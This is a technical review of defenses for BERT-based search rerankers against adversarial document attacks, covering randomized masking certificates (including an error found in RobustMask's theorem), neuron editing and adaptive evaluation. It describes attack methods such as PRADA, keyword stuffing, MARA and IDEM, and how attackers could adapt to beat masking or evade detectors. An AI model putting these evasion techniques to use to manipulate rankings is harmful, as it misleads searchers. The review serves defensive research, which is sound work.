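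*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to text classification as RanMASK. BERT suits this approach because it learns language by guessing hidden words, so it already has a symbol for a missing word. RanMASK trains the classifier on masked text and then takes a vote over masked copies of each input. The table shows its accuracy at sorting news by topic and at judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. "Certified words" is the largest number of arbitrary word changes that more than half of the texts provably withstand.

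| Words hidden | Topic accuracy | Certified words | Sentiment accuracy | Certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news story point to its topic, so a few visible words are usually enough to identify it. The sentiment of a sentence often depends on one word, such as "love". Masking 90% of the words hides that word in most copies, so the classifier does no better than chance.

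### How RobustMask ranks documents

RobustMask starts from a BERT reranker trained to compare pairs of documents. BERT processes the query with each document separately and produces two numbers for each. The model subtracts one document's numbers from the other's and converts the result into a probability that the first document is more relevant. Training includes each pair in both orders so that the order doesn't reveal which document is more relevant. To rank a list, the model uses only one of the two numbers as each document's relevance score.

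Liu and colleagues then fine-tune this model on masked text, hiding a fresh random selection of words in every training batch. At search time, the defended reranker randomly masks each document multiple times, scores every masked copy and averages the scores. The paper also describes a majority vote, in which the model decides for each masked copy which of two documents is more relevant, but the theorem is about the averaged score.

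### How far altered words can raise the average

Suppose a document d has T words, each mask leaves k of them visible, and the attacker replaces R words to produce d′. Of the C(T, k) possible masks, C(T − R, k) hide every altered word. The chance that at least one altered word is visible is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k).

When a mask hides all the altered words, the masked copies of d and d′ are the same text and get the same score. The averages can differ only through the other masks, so

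f̄(q, d′) − f̄(q, d) = Δ(β − γ) ≤ βΔ ≤ Δ,

where β is the mean score of the altered document over the masks that show an altered word, and γ is the mean score of the original over the same masks. Both lie between 0 and 1. The limit Δ is attainable, because a reranker could give 0 to every copy of the original and 1 to every copy with an altered word in it.

For a 58-word passage, Δ takes these values:

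| Words altered | 30% hidden (41 visible) | 60% hidden (23 visible) | 90% hidden (6 visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 17 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |

A list has certified top-K robustness against R altered words if the document at rank K leads every lower document by more than Δ. At 90% masking, the lead must exceed 0.10 for one altered word, 0.28 for three and 0.89 for seventeen (about 30% of the passage). PRADA changes four or five words in a passage of this length, so a certificate against it would need a lead of about 0.4. With 1,000 copies per document, CertDR's allowance for sampling error would add 0.086 to each of these leads.

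At 30% masking, even one altered word requires a lead of 0.71, so useful certificates need heavy masking. But heavy masking brings the scores of good and bad documents closer together. Suppose a passage is relevant because of one word, and the reranker gives it a score of 0 whenever that word is hidden. At 90% masking, the word is visible in about a tenth of the copies, so the passage's average score can't exceed about 0.10. An attacker who puts one well-chosen word into an irrelevant passage could raise its average by just as much. Only passages whose relevance shows in many different words can have a lead large enough for a certificate.

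### An extra factor in the printed theorem

The theorem in the RobustMask paper limits the rise to αβΔ instead of βΔ, where α = 1 / C(T, k). When 6 of 58 words stay visible, there are about 40 million possible masks, so α is about 0.000000025.

The factor α is a mistake, as a two-word document shows. Suppose each mask leaves one word visible and the reranker scores both original words 0. The attacker replaces one of them with a word that scores 1. Half of the masks show the new word, so the average score rises from 0 to 1/2. Here Δ = 1/2 and β = 1, so βΔ equals the actual rise. The theorem also multiplies by α, which is 1/2 here, so its limit is 1/4, half the actual rise.

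The slip is in the last step of the proof. An average over masks weights each mask's score by α, the probability of drawing that mask. Δ is the sum of these weights over the masks that show an altered word, so it already includes α, but the proof multiplies by α again. (The proof also drops the "1 −" from Δ at one point, although the theorem includes it.) Neither of the earlier papers has this extra α. Levine and Feizi use Δ alone, while Zeng and colleagues use βΔ and use α for the error rate of their statistical estimate.

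With the extra factor, a lead of 0.000000025 is enough to certify a 58-word passage at 90% masking, even if the attacker can replace all 58 words. Such an attacker could paste in the text of the top result, which would put the passage in the top ten. The sampling error with 1,000 copies is more than three million times the required lead.

### Why β has to be 1

Removing α does not fully repair the certificate, because the paper's method of estimating β also rules out a guarantee. β depends on how the reranker scores the attacker's text, which the search engine has not seen when it computes the certificate. RobustMask's algorithm instead picks random positions for the imagined changes, scores masked copies that show at least one of those positions, and averages the scores. An attacker chooses both the positions and the words to get the highest score, so β could be far above this estimate.

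Suppose the passage at rank 10 has an average score of 0.35, the one at rank 11 has 0.10, and the attacker may alter three words at 90% masking. If the defender estimates β as 0.10, the lower passage can apparently rise only to 0.13, well below 0.35, so the list looks safe. With β = 1, the lower passage could reach 0.38 and overtake the one at rank 10. A guarantee against every attacker has to use β = 1, as Levine and Feizi in effect do. Liu and colleagues present their smaller β as an improvement because it tightens the certificates.

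The estimate comes from RanMASK, where it causes less trouble. An attack on a classifier can lower the vote for the right class, which at worst loses all the votes it had in the copies that show an altered word. β therefore describes the original text, which the defender can examine. Even so, Zeng and colleagues average over random positions instead of looking for the worst ones, and then replace β with the overall vote share. If that share is 90% and Δ is 0.43, setting β to 0.9 means the share can fall only to 51%, so the text gets a certificate. But if the dissenting votes all come from copies that hide the attacked words, β is 1 and the share can fall to 47%. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defense for text classifiers, uses the same shortcut.

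RobustMask's vote between two documents would allow a sound repair. The attacker wants the higher-ranked document to lose votes, so β again describes known text and can safely be set to 1. The document at rank K would keep its majority if its vote share exceeded 0.5 + Δ. The search engine would have to hold a vote between that document and each document below the cutoff, and rank documents by votes instead of average scores.

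### What the reported certificates are worth

Liu and colleagues report a certified robust query rate of 58% at K = 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also report certifying more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten against any change to up to 30% of the text.

The printed formula can't have produced these figures on its own, because it would certify nearly every list against any number of changes. The experiments may have used a vote like RanMASK's. Liu and colleagues attribute their lower rates at heavy masking to the model refusing to predict more often, which fits a vote better than a comparison of averages. The paper doesn't link to code that would show which method the experiments used.

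If the test was a vote, the 58% could be roughly right for very small attacks. At 90% masking, a certificate against one altered word requires the tenth document to beat the eleventh in a little over 60% of the copies, which could well happen for more than half of the queries. Even then, the 58% would not be comparable to CertDR's percentage, because this certificate covers any change to a single word, while CertDR's covers synonym swaps of every word.

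Neither test supports the claim about 30% of the text. A vote certificate requires Δ to be below 0.5, because even a unanimous vote is sure to keep its majority only if fewer than half the votes change. With 17 of 58 words altered, Δ is 0.504 when each copy shows two words, so a certificate would be possible only if each copy showed a single word. With averaged scores at 90% masking, the tenth document would have to score 0.89 higher than the eleventh, and a list can have at most one gap that large.

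Certificates for text classifiers are far smaller. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) retested RanMASK on five collections whose texts averaged 38 to 385 words. In its main results, the median certificate covered two to seven words, roughly 1% to 5% of the text. On the news topics, it certified four words at 90% masking, one fewer than Zeng and colleagues had. At that masking rate, a vote certificate can't cover more than six words, however long the text is.

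A sound guarantee against changes to 30% of the text would also be undesirable. Seventeen words are enough to answer most queries directly. If no seventeen new words could move a passage into the top ten, an honest author couldn't get it there by adding the answer either. CertDR avoids this problem because it covers only synonym substitutions, which should leave the meaning largely unchanged.

### Protection measured in attacks

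The tests with actual attacks do not depend on the proof. Liu and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT and on BGE, a widely used dense retriever, using the TREC DL 2019 queries. The attacks were PRADA, PAT, keyword stuffing, which puts the query at the front of the passage, and semantic collisions, which put an irrelevant machine-written string there that the reranker scores as relevant.

The table shows the results for the top ten. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better, although the paper's caption calls them a "defense success rate". The undefended models have the highest values, and the paper's text describes the figures as the attacker's successes.

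| Model and defense | PRADA | Keyword stuffing | Collisions | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 78.6% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| BERT, training with PGD | 38.1% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% |
| BERT, training on PAT's attacks | 31.0% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% |
| BERT, 30% masking | 38.1% | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| BERT, 60% masking | 33.3% | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| BERT, 90% masking | 23.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
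| BGE, none | 35.7% | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| BGE, 60% masking | 2.4% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| BGE, 90% masking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 41 or 42, so each attack seems to have had about one try per query. PRADA's successes against BERT fell from 33 to 14 with 60% masking and to 10 with 90%. The drop from 33 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 14 and 10 could easily be chance.

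Success in this test probably means that the document at rank 11 overtakes the one at rank 10, because the paper's theory compares these two documents and its discussion of PAT mentions swapping neighbors in the ranking. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those in the PRADA, PIAT or CertDR studies, which count a rise from any starting rank. The introduction of the RobustMask paper nevertheless says the method reduces PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% matches CertDR's result on certified passage lists, but the 16.7% appears in neither table of attack results.

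Masking protects BERT even at rates where no certificate is possible. At 30% masking, Δ for five altered words is above 0.99, so at least one of them is visible in almost every copy. But all five are visible in only 16% of copies, and at 90% masking in about one in a million. Zeng and colleagues based RanMASK on the observation that an attack that relies on several words often fails when some are missing.

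Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not match RobustMask. Masking at 60% or more is clearly better against keyword stuffing and collisions. But against PRADA, a reranker trained on PAT's attacks allowed 13 successes, one fewer than 60% masking, although PAT inserts text and PRADA replaces words. For the top 20, masking looked better against PRADA, which succeeded in 23.8% of attempts against 60% masking and 50.0% against the reranker trained on PAT's attacks, but PAT succeeded slightly more often against 60% masking than against the undefended reranker (26.8% versus 24.4%).

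The zeros for BGE are weak evidence of robustness because Liu and colleagues do not report how well it ranks unattacked passages with masking. A model that can barely use the text of the passages will not respond to any change in their wording, including an attacker's.

### What hiding words costs

On clean MS MARCO passages, the BERT reranker's MRR@10 fell from 0.343 to 0.340 after training with 30% masking and to 0.341 with 60%. On TREC DL 2019, it fell from 0.857 to 0.845 and 0.836, respectively, while NDCG@10 rose slightly. These losses are much smaller than CertDR's in the same comparison.

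However, the figures seem to describe a different ranker from the one that resists attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute the small losses to training the model on masked text but testing it on unmasked text, which implies that the model scored each whole passage once, without averaging. CertDR's score does include averaging over random copies, so the comparison favors RobustMask. Liu and colleagues tested the ranker with averaging in the absence of an attack only on TREC DL 2019, where they describe a minor decline in most cases. They say the 6,980 MS MARCO queries would have taken too long.

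They report no clean MS MARCO score for 90% masking, where protection was strongest. At that rate, six words stay visible, and a query term that occurs once in a passage is missing from nine out of ten masked copies. Judging relevance often depends on a few such words, so the loss in clean performance may be closer to RanMASK's loss on sentiment than to its loss on news topics.

Averaging also multiplies the computation. Liu and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 masked copies per document and found little difference in MRR@10. With 100 candidates, these settings require 5,000 to 20,000 runs of the reranker per query instead of 100. They call the overhead low because the model is small and can score copies in parallel. But the MS MARCO test they skipped, with 1,000 candidates per query, would have taken at least 349 million runs. Even 200 copies are too few for certificates, because CertDR's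 inequality then allows a possible error of 0.19, nearly twice the lead needed to certify against one altered word at 90% masking.

### Inserted words

RobustMask's theorem covers only replacements. To fit keyword stuffing, collisions and PAT into it, Liu and colleagues inserted the attacker's text at the front of the passage and cut the same number of words from the end. This moves every remaining word to a new position. Because the theorem counts changes position by position, nearly the whole passage counts as changed. A certificate for a few altered words would not cover these attacks, even though masking reduced their success in practice.

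CERT-ED removes this limitation by deleting each word with a fixed probability instead of masking it. If this removes an inserted word, the remaining text could also have come from the original. Masking an inserted word doesn't have this effect, because the mask symbol still takes up a position.

Huang and colleagues prove that a vote can't change under r or fewer insertions, deletions and replacements in any combination, where

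r = ⌊ log_p ( (2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2 ) ⌋.

Here p is the probability of deleting a word, μ₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's vote share, and μ₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. With p = 0.9 and a nearly unanimous vote, r is 6, the same as the maximum for masking. On satirical news texts averaging 385 words, at 95% deletion or masking, CERT-ED's median certificate covered eight edits and RanMASK's covered seven replacements. CERT-ED also classified more of the texts correctly, 92.1% versus 90.1%, and ran about three times as fast. RanMASK was more accurate on the short news items, where a visible word's position probably carries more of the information.

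Huang and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the argument carries over to a reranker's average score. If an attacker inserts one word and p is 0.9, nine tenths of the copies lose that word and are distributed exactly like copies of the original. The remaining tenth can score at most 1, so

f̄(q, d′) ≤ 0.9 f̄(q, d) + 0.1.

A passage with an average of 0.10 could then rise no higher than 0.19, wherever the attacker put the word. This limit would cover the one-word insertion that Karmakar and colleagues used to promote 91% of documents, if the reranker still ranked well with nine tenths of each passage masked.

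## Editing the neurons that react most to an attack

In *Stop Hardening Everything*, Liu and colleagues present Search in the Model, a method that defends a trained reranker by adjusting only 128 of its neurons. On monoBERT, a BERT reranker, it took about 24 minutes, compared with 15 hours for PIAT, and fewer attacks succeeded. Ranking effectiveness without attacks stayed about the same in most tests.

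### Why a few neurons might matter most

Each layer of BERT has an attention step, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each word's vector separately. The feed-forward step consists of a few thousand neurons. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, define such a neuron by its activation, a single number computed from the word's vector x:

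a = φ(w · x + b),

where w is a list of input weights, b is a constant and φ is a fixed function. The neuron multiplies a second list of weights by its activation and adds the result to the word's vector.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attack does most of its damage by disturbing a small number of neurons. Adversarial training updates every parameter, so it also changes parts of the model that did not need repair. In their view, this wastes computation and can harm the rankings of clean documents.

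Other research on monoBERT makes it plausible that a few neurons can control a ranking. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each neuron, including those in the attention step, contributes to the model's judgments, then switched off the most important ones. Switching off the 0.1% that contributed most to "not relevant" judgments, roughly 200 neurons, lowered NDCG@10 on MS MARCO by 43%. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed it by about 0.1%. However, these neurons affect ordinary relevance judgments and may not be the ones an attack exploits.

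In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much the output of each neuron in an image classifier differs between a clean image and its attacked version. They then scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive tenth of the neurons. A reduction of 5% made the classifier somewhat more robust, but at about 30% it could no longer classify even clean images. The same reduction in other neurons had little effect. The sensitive neurons evidently also help classify clean images, which is a reason to repair them instead of removing them.

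### Finding and adjusting the neurons

Search in the Model starts with 500 pairs, each containing a clean document and an attacked version of it. The defender runs both versions through the reranker and records how much each neuron's activation changes. The defender then multiplies this change by a gradient-based weight, which measures how strongly the ranking depends on that neuron, to get a vulnerability score V(n) for each neuron n. Without the weight, a neuron whose activation changes a lot but hardly affects the ranking would get a high score.

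The next step is to choose 128 neurons. The smaller standard version of BERT has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which allow more than 10³⁶⁸ different choices, so the method adds one neuron at a time. If S is the set chosen so far, the next neuron is the one with the highest value of

λ V(n) − (1 − λ) · max over m in S of sim(n, m),

where sim(n, m) measures how similarly two neurons react to the attacks, and λ = 0.7. Search engines have long used the same kind of rule, called maximal marginal relevance, to avoid filling a results page with near-duplicates.

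In this invented example, three neurons raise the scores of four attacked documents by the amounts shown. V is the average of each row, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two rows.

| Neuron | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

A defender who went by V alone would pick A and B. The rule also picks A first, but B is almost identical to A, so B's value falls to 0.7 × 0.43 − 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0. C has nothing in common with A, so its value is 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.23, and the rule picks it second.

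Suppose each document drops out of the top ten once the repairs take at least 0.6 off its score. Repairing A is enough to remove documents 1 and 2, so repairing B as well adds nothing. Repairing C removes documents 3 and 4. But if each document had to lose 1.5, repairing A and B would stop two attacks, and repairing A and C would stop none. The rule therefore relies on one repair usually being enough when several neurons fail together.

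Finally, the defender adjusts the parameters of the chosen neurons so that attacked text activates them in the same way as clean text. If L is the gap between the two sets of activations, each update is

θ ← θ − η · sign(∇L),

where θ stands for the parameters of the chosen neurons and η is a small step size. Because only the sign of the gradient matters, each parameter moves by the same small amount. Liu and colleagues call this an "inverse perturbation". A well-known attack on image classifiers takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction, changing the pixels to raise the classifier's loss. The paper doesn't give the number of updates, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

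The gap L would also be zero for a neuron that gave the same output for every text and so contributed nothing to the ranking. Editing only 128 neurons limits the harm if this happens. When Liu and colleagues switched off all the chosen neurons, clean MRR@10 fell only from 0.383 to 0.372.

### In what sense the method is training-free

The method involves training in the usual sense, because it computes a loss on examples and changes parameters to reduce it, although Liu and colleagues describe it as "training-free". It also needs 500 attacked documents. Their abstract presents the method as needing no generation of adversarial data, but this holds only if the defender has already collected real attacked documents.

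The method is better described as a very small fine-tuning run that needs no relevance labels. Like PIAT, it tries to make the model respond to attacked text as it does to clean text. PIAT compares final scores and updates the whole model, while Search in the Model compares activations and updates 128 neurons. In this comparison, PIAT trained on a million examples, 2,000 times as many as Search in the Model.

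The paper reports editing less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, but the share is larger. In the smaller BERT, each feed-forward neuron has 768 input weights, one constant and 768 output weights, so 128 neurons have about 197,000 parameters, or 0.18% of the model's 110 million. In the larger BERT, which has 340 million parameters, the input weights and constants of 128 neurons alone make up 0.04%. The edit is still tiny, and the discrepancy does not affect the measured protection.

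### The attack used for the comparison

*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) introduced MARA, an attack that combines word, phrase and sentence edits. The attacker trains two models, called agents, with the help of a surrogate reranker. The first agent uses the surrogate's gradients to mark vulnerable words, phrases and sentences. Existing attacks then supply a replacement for each. PRADA replaces single words, PLAT uses BART to reword phrases, and PAT's triggers replace whole sentences. The second agent picks these edits one at a time until it has used up a budget of 25 words.

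The agents learn by trial and error. They earn a reward when an edit raises the surrogate's score, and a larger one if the edit changes few words. ChatGPT also grades the altered document's fluency and its similarity to the original, and these grades count toward the reward.

MARA is much stronger than synonym substitution alone. In one test on MS MARCO with a BERT reranker, attackers tried to promote the five lowest-ranked of each query's 100 candidate documents. With the same 25-word budget, MARA moved 36.9% of them into the top ten, compared with 25.8% for the sentence-insertion attack IDEM and 9.6% for PRADA, which only substitutes synonyms.

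### Results on seen and unseen attacks

Liu and colleagues compared the defenses on MARA and on FSAP, an attack in which a language model generates misleading text from a few examples. They built each defense once with MARA as the seen attack and once with FSAP, and tested each version on both attacks. As in the PRADA and PIAT tests, they attacked nine documents per query. The table shows the attack success rates for monoBERT on MS MARCO.

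| Defense | Built with MARA, tested on MARA | Built with MARA, tested on FSAP | Built with FSAP, tested on FSAP | Built with FSAP, tested on MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.3% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| CertDR | 59.2% | 68.8% | 61.5% | 67.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.2% | 67.5% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| PIAT | 48.3% | 59.1% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| Search in the Model | 39.2% | 47.6% | 41.8% | 45.5% |

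Search in the Model does best in every column, and unseen attacks succeed slightly less often against it than seen attacks do against PIAT. Its lead looks smaller in MRR@10. With FSAP as the seen attack, MRR@10 under attack was 0.361 with Search in the Model, 0.348 with PIAT and 0.298 without a defense.

All the defenses appear to protect less well against unseen attacks, but some of this loss probably comes from the test itself, because the attacks labeled as unseen seem to have been harsher versions. CertDR's protection should not depend on which attack is labeled as seen, yet MARA's success rate against it was 59.2% as the seen attack and 67.2% as the unseen one. Even with no defense, MARA lowered the reranker's MRR@10 on the TREC DL 2019 queries from 0.825 to 0.638 as the seen attack and to 0.583 as the unseen one. With Search in the Model, each attack's success rate was about six points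 higher when unseen, compared with seven to eight points for CertDR, so it is unclear whether the method loses any protection against unseen attacks.

None of these tests uses synonym substitution alone. Some of MARA's edits were synonym swaps, but the results don't show how well the edited reranker would resist an attacker who could only swap synonyms. Such an attack is weaker, which favors the defense, but synonyms may disturb different neurons from those that react to rewritten sentences.

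The effect on clean rankings depends on the model and on the attack that supplied the 500 pairs. For monoBERT on MS MARCO, clean MRR@10 rose from 0.383 to 0.388 with pairs from MARA, slightly above PIAT's 0.386, and fell to 0.382 with pairs from FSAP. For monoT5, it rose from 0.394 to 0.395 with MARA but fell to 0.384 with FSAP. The small gains are probably chance or a side effect, because the method isn't designed to improve clean rankings.

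The TREC DL 2019 results are similar. With MARA as the seen attack, the attack success rates on monoBERT were 37.1% for MARA and 44.5% for FSAP, compared with 45.4% and 55.2% under PIAT. Clean MRR@10 rose from 0.825 to 0.839, but with only 43 queries, that gain is equivalent to little more than one right answer moving from second place to first. For monoT5 with pairs from FSAP, clean MRR@10 fell from 0.851 to 0.827, a slightly larger loss than PIAT's.

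### Which part of the method provides the protection

Liu and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the method on monoBERT, with FSAP as the seen attack. They also compared the method with SNS, the defense from the 2019 study of image classifiers. SNS selects the most sensitive neurons without checking whether they fail in the same way.

| Version | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success rate |
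|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the Model | 0.382 | 0.361 | 41.8% |
| Neurons chosen by vulnerability score alone | 0.380 | 0.355 | 43.6% |
| Chosen neurons switched off | 0.372 | 0.346 | 46.9% |
| SNS | 0.369 | 0.353 | 45.7% |

Choosing neurons that fail differently lowers the attack success rate by only 1.8 points. This is less than half of the method's 3.9-point lead over SNS, and the step explains little of the difference in clean effectiveness, although Liu and colleagues attribute their lead to it. The rest must come from other features of the method, such as the gradient weights.

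Just switching off the chosen neurons lowers the attack success rate from 97.4% to 46.9%, below PIAT's 50.4%, and reduces clean MRR@10 by only 3%. This is the best evidence that a few neurons account for much of the vulnerability. It also suggests that these neurons are mostly different from the roughly 200 whose removal cut monoBERT's NDCG@10 by 43%.

Liu and colleagues left out an important comparison, which is editing 128 randomly chosen neurons. An attack fitted closely to one model may fail after any change to that model, and a random edit would show how much of the protection comes simply from changing the model. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in their 2019 study, using CIFAR-10 images under a strong attack. Accuracy was 37.4% with plain adversarial training. It rose to 39.6% when they also stabilized the most sensitive tenth of the neurons, and fell to 35.5% when they stabilized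 a random tenth instead. The choice of neurons mattered there, but stabilizing the sensitive ones added only about two percentage points to the accuracy from adversarial training.

Attention may be another source of vulnerability. Vast and colleagues (2026) found that some of a cross-encoder's most important components are attention heads that match words in the query with the same or related words in the document. An attacker who swaps in a synonym closer to the query probably exploits these heads. Editing feed-forward neurons leaves the heads unchanged and can only correct their effects later in the model.

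Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 500 pairs may bias the choice of neurons toward the attacks in that sample. They also warn that new weak points may appear after the edit. Because the procedure is quick, a search engine could repeat it as new attacks appear, but each run would need examples of the new attack and the original documents.

### Reducing the influence of every word

*Impact-Aware Retrieval Defense* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also offers an alternative to adversarial training. They object that both adversarial training and certification by averaging need extensive supervision. Their method, IAD, uses three ways of masking words so that removing any word from a document hardly changes the ranking. They combine this with a theoretical limit on how far an attack can move a document's score.

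A short calculation shows why stability under removal helps against substitution. Suppose that removing any one word changes a document's score by at most δ. An attacker replaces one word of d to produce d′. If the defender removes the word at that position from both texts, the same text d⁻ remains, so

f(q, d′) − f(q, d) = [f(q, d′) − f(q, d⁻)] + [f(q, d⁻) − f(q, d)] ≤ 2δ.

By the same argument, R substitutions can raise the score by at most 2Rδ. With δ = 0.01, five substitutions could add no more than 0.10, whatever words the attacker chose.

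The calculation works only if the limit δ also holds for the attacker's text. Training on ordinary documents can make large changes rare, but it doesn't rule them out for words an attacker chose because the reranker reacts too strongly to them. Like heavy masking, a small δ could also harm clean rankings when a passage's relevance depends on a single word.

In tests on three retrieval benchmarks, IAD improved mean reciprocal rank by up to 29.4% over the best earlier method. This gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 0.25 to about 0.32.

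## How the defenses fare against attackers who adapt

The studies that introduced the five defenses tested them with existing attacks, none of which takes the defense into account. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it, would probably succeed more often than the attacks in those studies did. CertDR's certificates hold against adaptive attackers, but only for the few lists that pass its test and only for synonym swaps. Newer attacks use language models to write whole sentences or documents, and a defense built for synonym swaps may not stop them at all.

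### Three tests of a defense

The easiest test of a defense uses the same attack it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained and tested PIAT only on PRADA-style synonym swaps and left other attacks to future work. A harder test uses a different attack that wasn't designed around the defense. For example, a detector trained on PRADA misses nearly all of IDEM's sentences. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defense and then looks for an attack that works despite it.

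The result also depends on whether the testers search for new word substitutions after adding the defense. In this invented example, three synonym swaps raise a document's score by different amounts before and after adversarial training.

| Swap | Gain before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| "buy" to "purchase" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "cheap" to "affordable" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "quick" to "fast" | 0.02 | 0.25 |

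An attacker who searches the original reranker picks "purchase", which has a gain of 0.30. If the testers reuse that swap on the trained reranker, the gain drops to 0.02, and the defense seems to remove 93% of the attack's effect. A new search on the trained reranker would find "fast", with a gain of 0.25, so the true reduction is 17%.

More generally, let g be the defended reranker and d_A the altered document that some attack produces within the permitted set B(d, ε). Then

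g(q, d_A) ≤ max over d′ in B(d, ε) of g(q, d′).

An experiment measures how well the tested attacks work. No matter how many of them fail, the best possible attacker could still do well. A certificate puts an upper limit on how well that attacker can do.

Attacks built against one model and reused on another can fail for trivial reasons. Chen and colleagues warn users of their detection benchmark that some altered passages may no longer outrank their originals on a different computer, even with the same reranker. They suspect this happens with PRADA's passages, because PRADA may raise scores only minimally. If small numerical differences between machines can make an attack fail, its failure against a retrained model is weak evidence that retraining protects the model.

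### Lessons from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading the easier tests can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked largely by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, for example through random steps. Standard attacks failed because they follow the gradient, but the harmful alterations still existed. Attacks that worked around the missing gradients broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, which is an encouraging precedent for PIAT.

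Developers then began to include their own adaptive tests, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they examined, even though the developers of each had attempted such tests. Tramèr and colleagues had to tailor the attack to each defense, so running a standard set of attacks can't replace adaptive testing.

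CertDR and RobustMask could mislead testers in a similar way, because both average a document's score over randomly altered copies. With 50 copies per document, RobustMask's smallest setting, the standard deviation of that average can be as high as 0.07. In a list of 100 documents with scores between 0 and 1, neighbors are on average at most 0.01 apart. If the search engine draws new copies for every request, this noise could change the document's rank. PRADA keeps a swap only if the rank improves, so it may discard good swaps and keep useless ones. A low success rate could then be due only to noise, which an attacker could reduce by repeating each rank check.

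### What each defense has faced

For each defense, the table lists the tests from the study that introduced it. "Queries" are requests the attacker may send to the system under attack.

| Defense | Attacks | New search against the defended system? | What the attacker knew | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT | PRADA-style swaps, as in training | Not stated in the main text | Order of the results | Not stated; PRADA's design implies up to 20 rank checks per passage |
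| Detectors | PRADA, PAT, IDEM | No | An imitation of the reranker, nothing about the detector | None to the detector |
| CertDR | PRADA | Not stated | Not stated; PRADA normally sees only the order of the results | Not stated |
| RobustMask | PRADA, PAT, keyword stuffing, collisions | Unclear | Unclear; no attack was designed around masking | Unclear |
| Search in the Model | MARA and FSAP, each as seen and unseen attack | Unclear | Unclear; neither attack was designed around the edit | Unclear |

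The PIAT paper does not say whether each defended version of a neural reranker faced newly generated attacks. For BM25, Liu and colleagues reused documents made to fool BERT. They mention reuse only there, so the neural rerankers probably faced attacks of their own. But those attacks may have been made against one version of a reranker and reused on the others. The 36.1% attack success rate against PIAT could therefore mean either that new attacks often failed or that word swaps made for another version no longer worked.

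The lack of an adaptive test matters more than usual for RobustMask. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier defenses for failing against new or adaptive attackers and offer their certificates as the remedy. Because of the error in the masking theorem, only the measured success rates still support the defense. Masking a few words often defeats existing attacks, but this may be because those attacks were tuned on the full text. An attacker who expects masking would prefer changes that still work when many words are hidden.

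Of the studies discussed here, Tamber and colleagues' (2026) comes closest to an adaptive evaluation of a ranking defense. Its editing attacks ran a new search of up to 512 steps against each trained reranker. Adversarial training adds no separate component that an attacker must evade, so a new search is most of what an adaptive test of it needs. Language-model swaps still usually succeeded, although PIAT could do much better against an attacker limited to synonyms.

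### What a fair test would require

A fair test of PIAT would rerun the whole attack from scratch after training. An attacker without access to the model would have to build a new surrogate from the defended reranker's results, because the old one imitates a model that is no longer in use. The test should also report the attack's success at several query limits, because a longer search can undo much of the apparent protection.

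Search in the Model needs the same kind of new search, and it is fast enough to repeat over several rounds. In each round, the defender could repair the neurons that the latest attack exploits, and the attacker could then search again. The edits would be removing weaknesses if the attack's success rate kept falling, but only moving them elsewhere if it returned to its old level each time.

For a detector, an altered document should count as a success only if it rises in the ranking and also escapes removal. If J(d′) is the detector's suspicion score and τ is the threshold for removal, the attacker's problem becomes

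maximize f(q, d′) subject to J(d′) < τ.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues does not test attackers who adapt, because its attackers produced their passages without regard to any detector. Even a very accurate detector could do badly against attackers who do adapt. RoBERTa, trained on all three attacks and reading only the passage, misses 6.4% of IDEM's passages. IDEM writes up to 500 candidate sentences for a passage. If the detector missed each resulting version independently at the same rate, about 32 of the 500 would escape. The versions resemble one another, so the misses would cluster in certain passages, but an attacker with many candidates to choose from would still evade detection more than 6.4% of the time.

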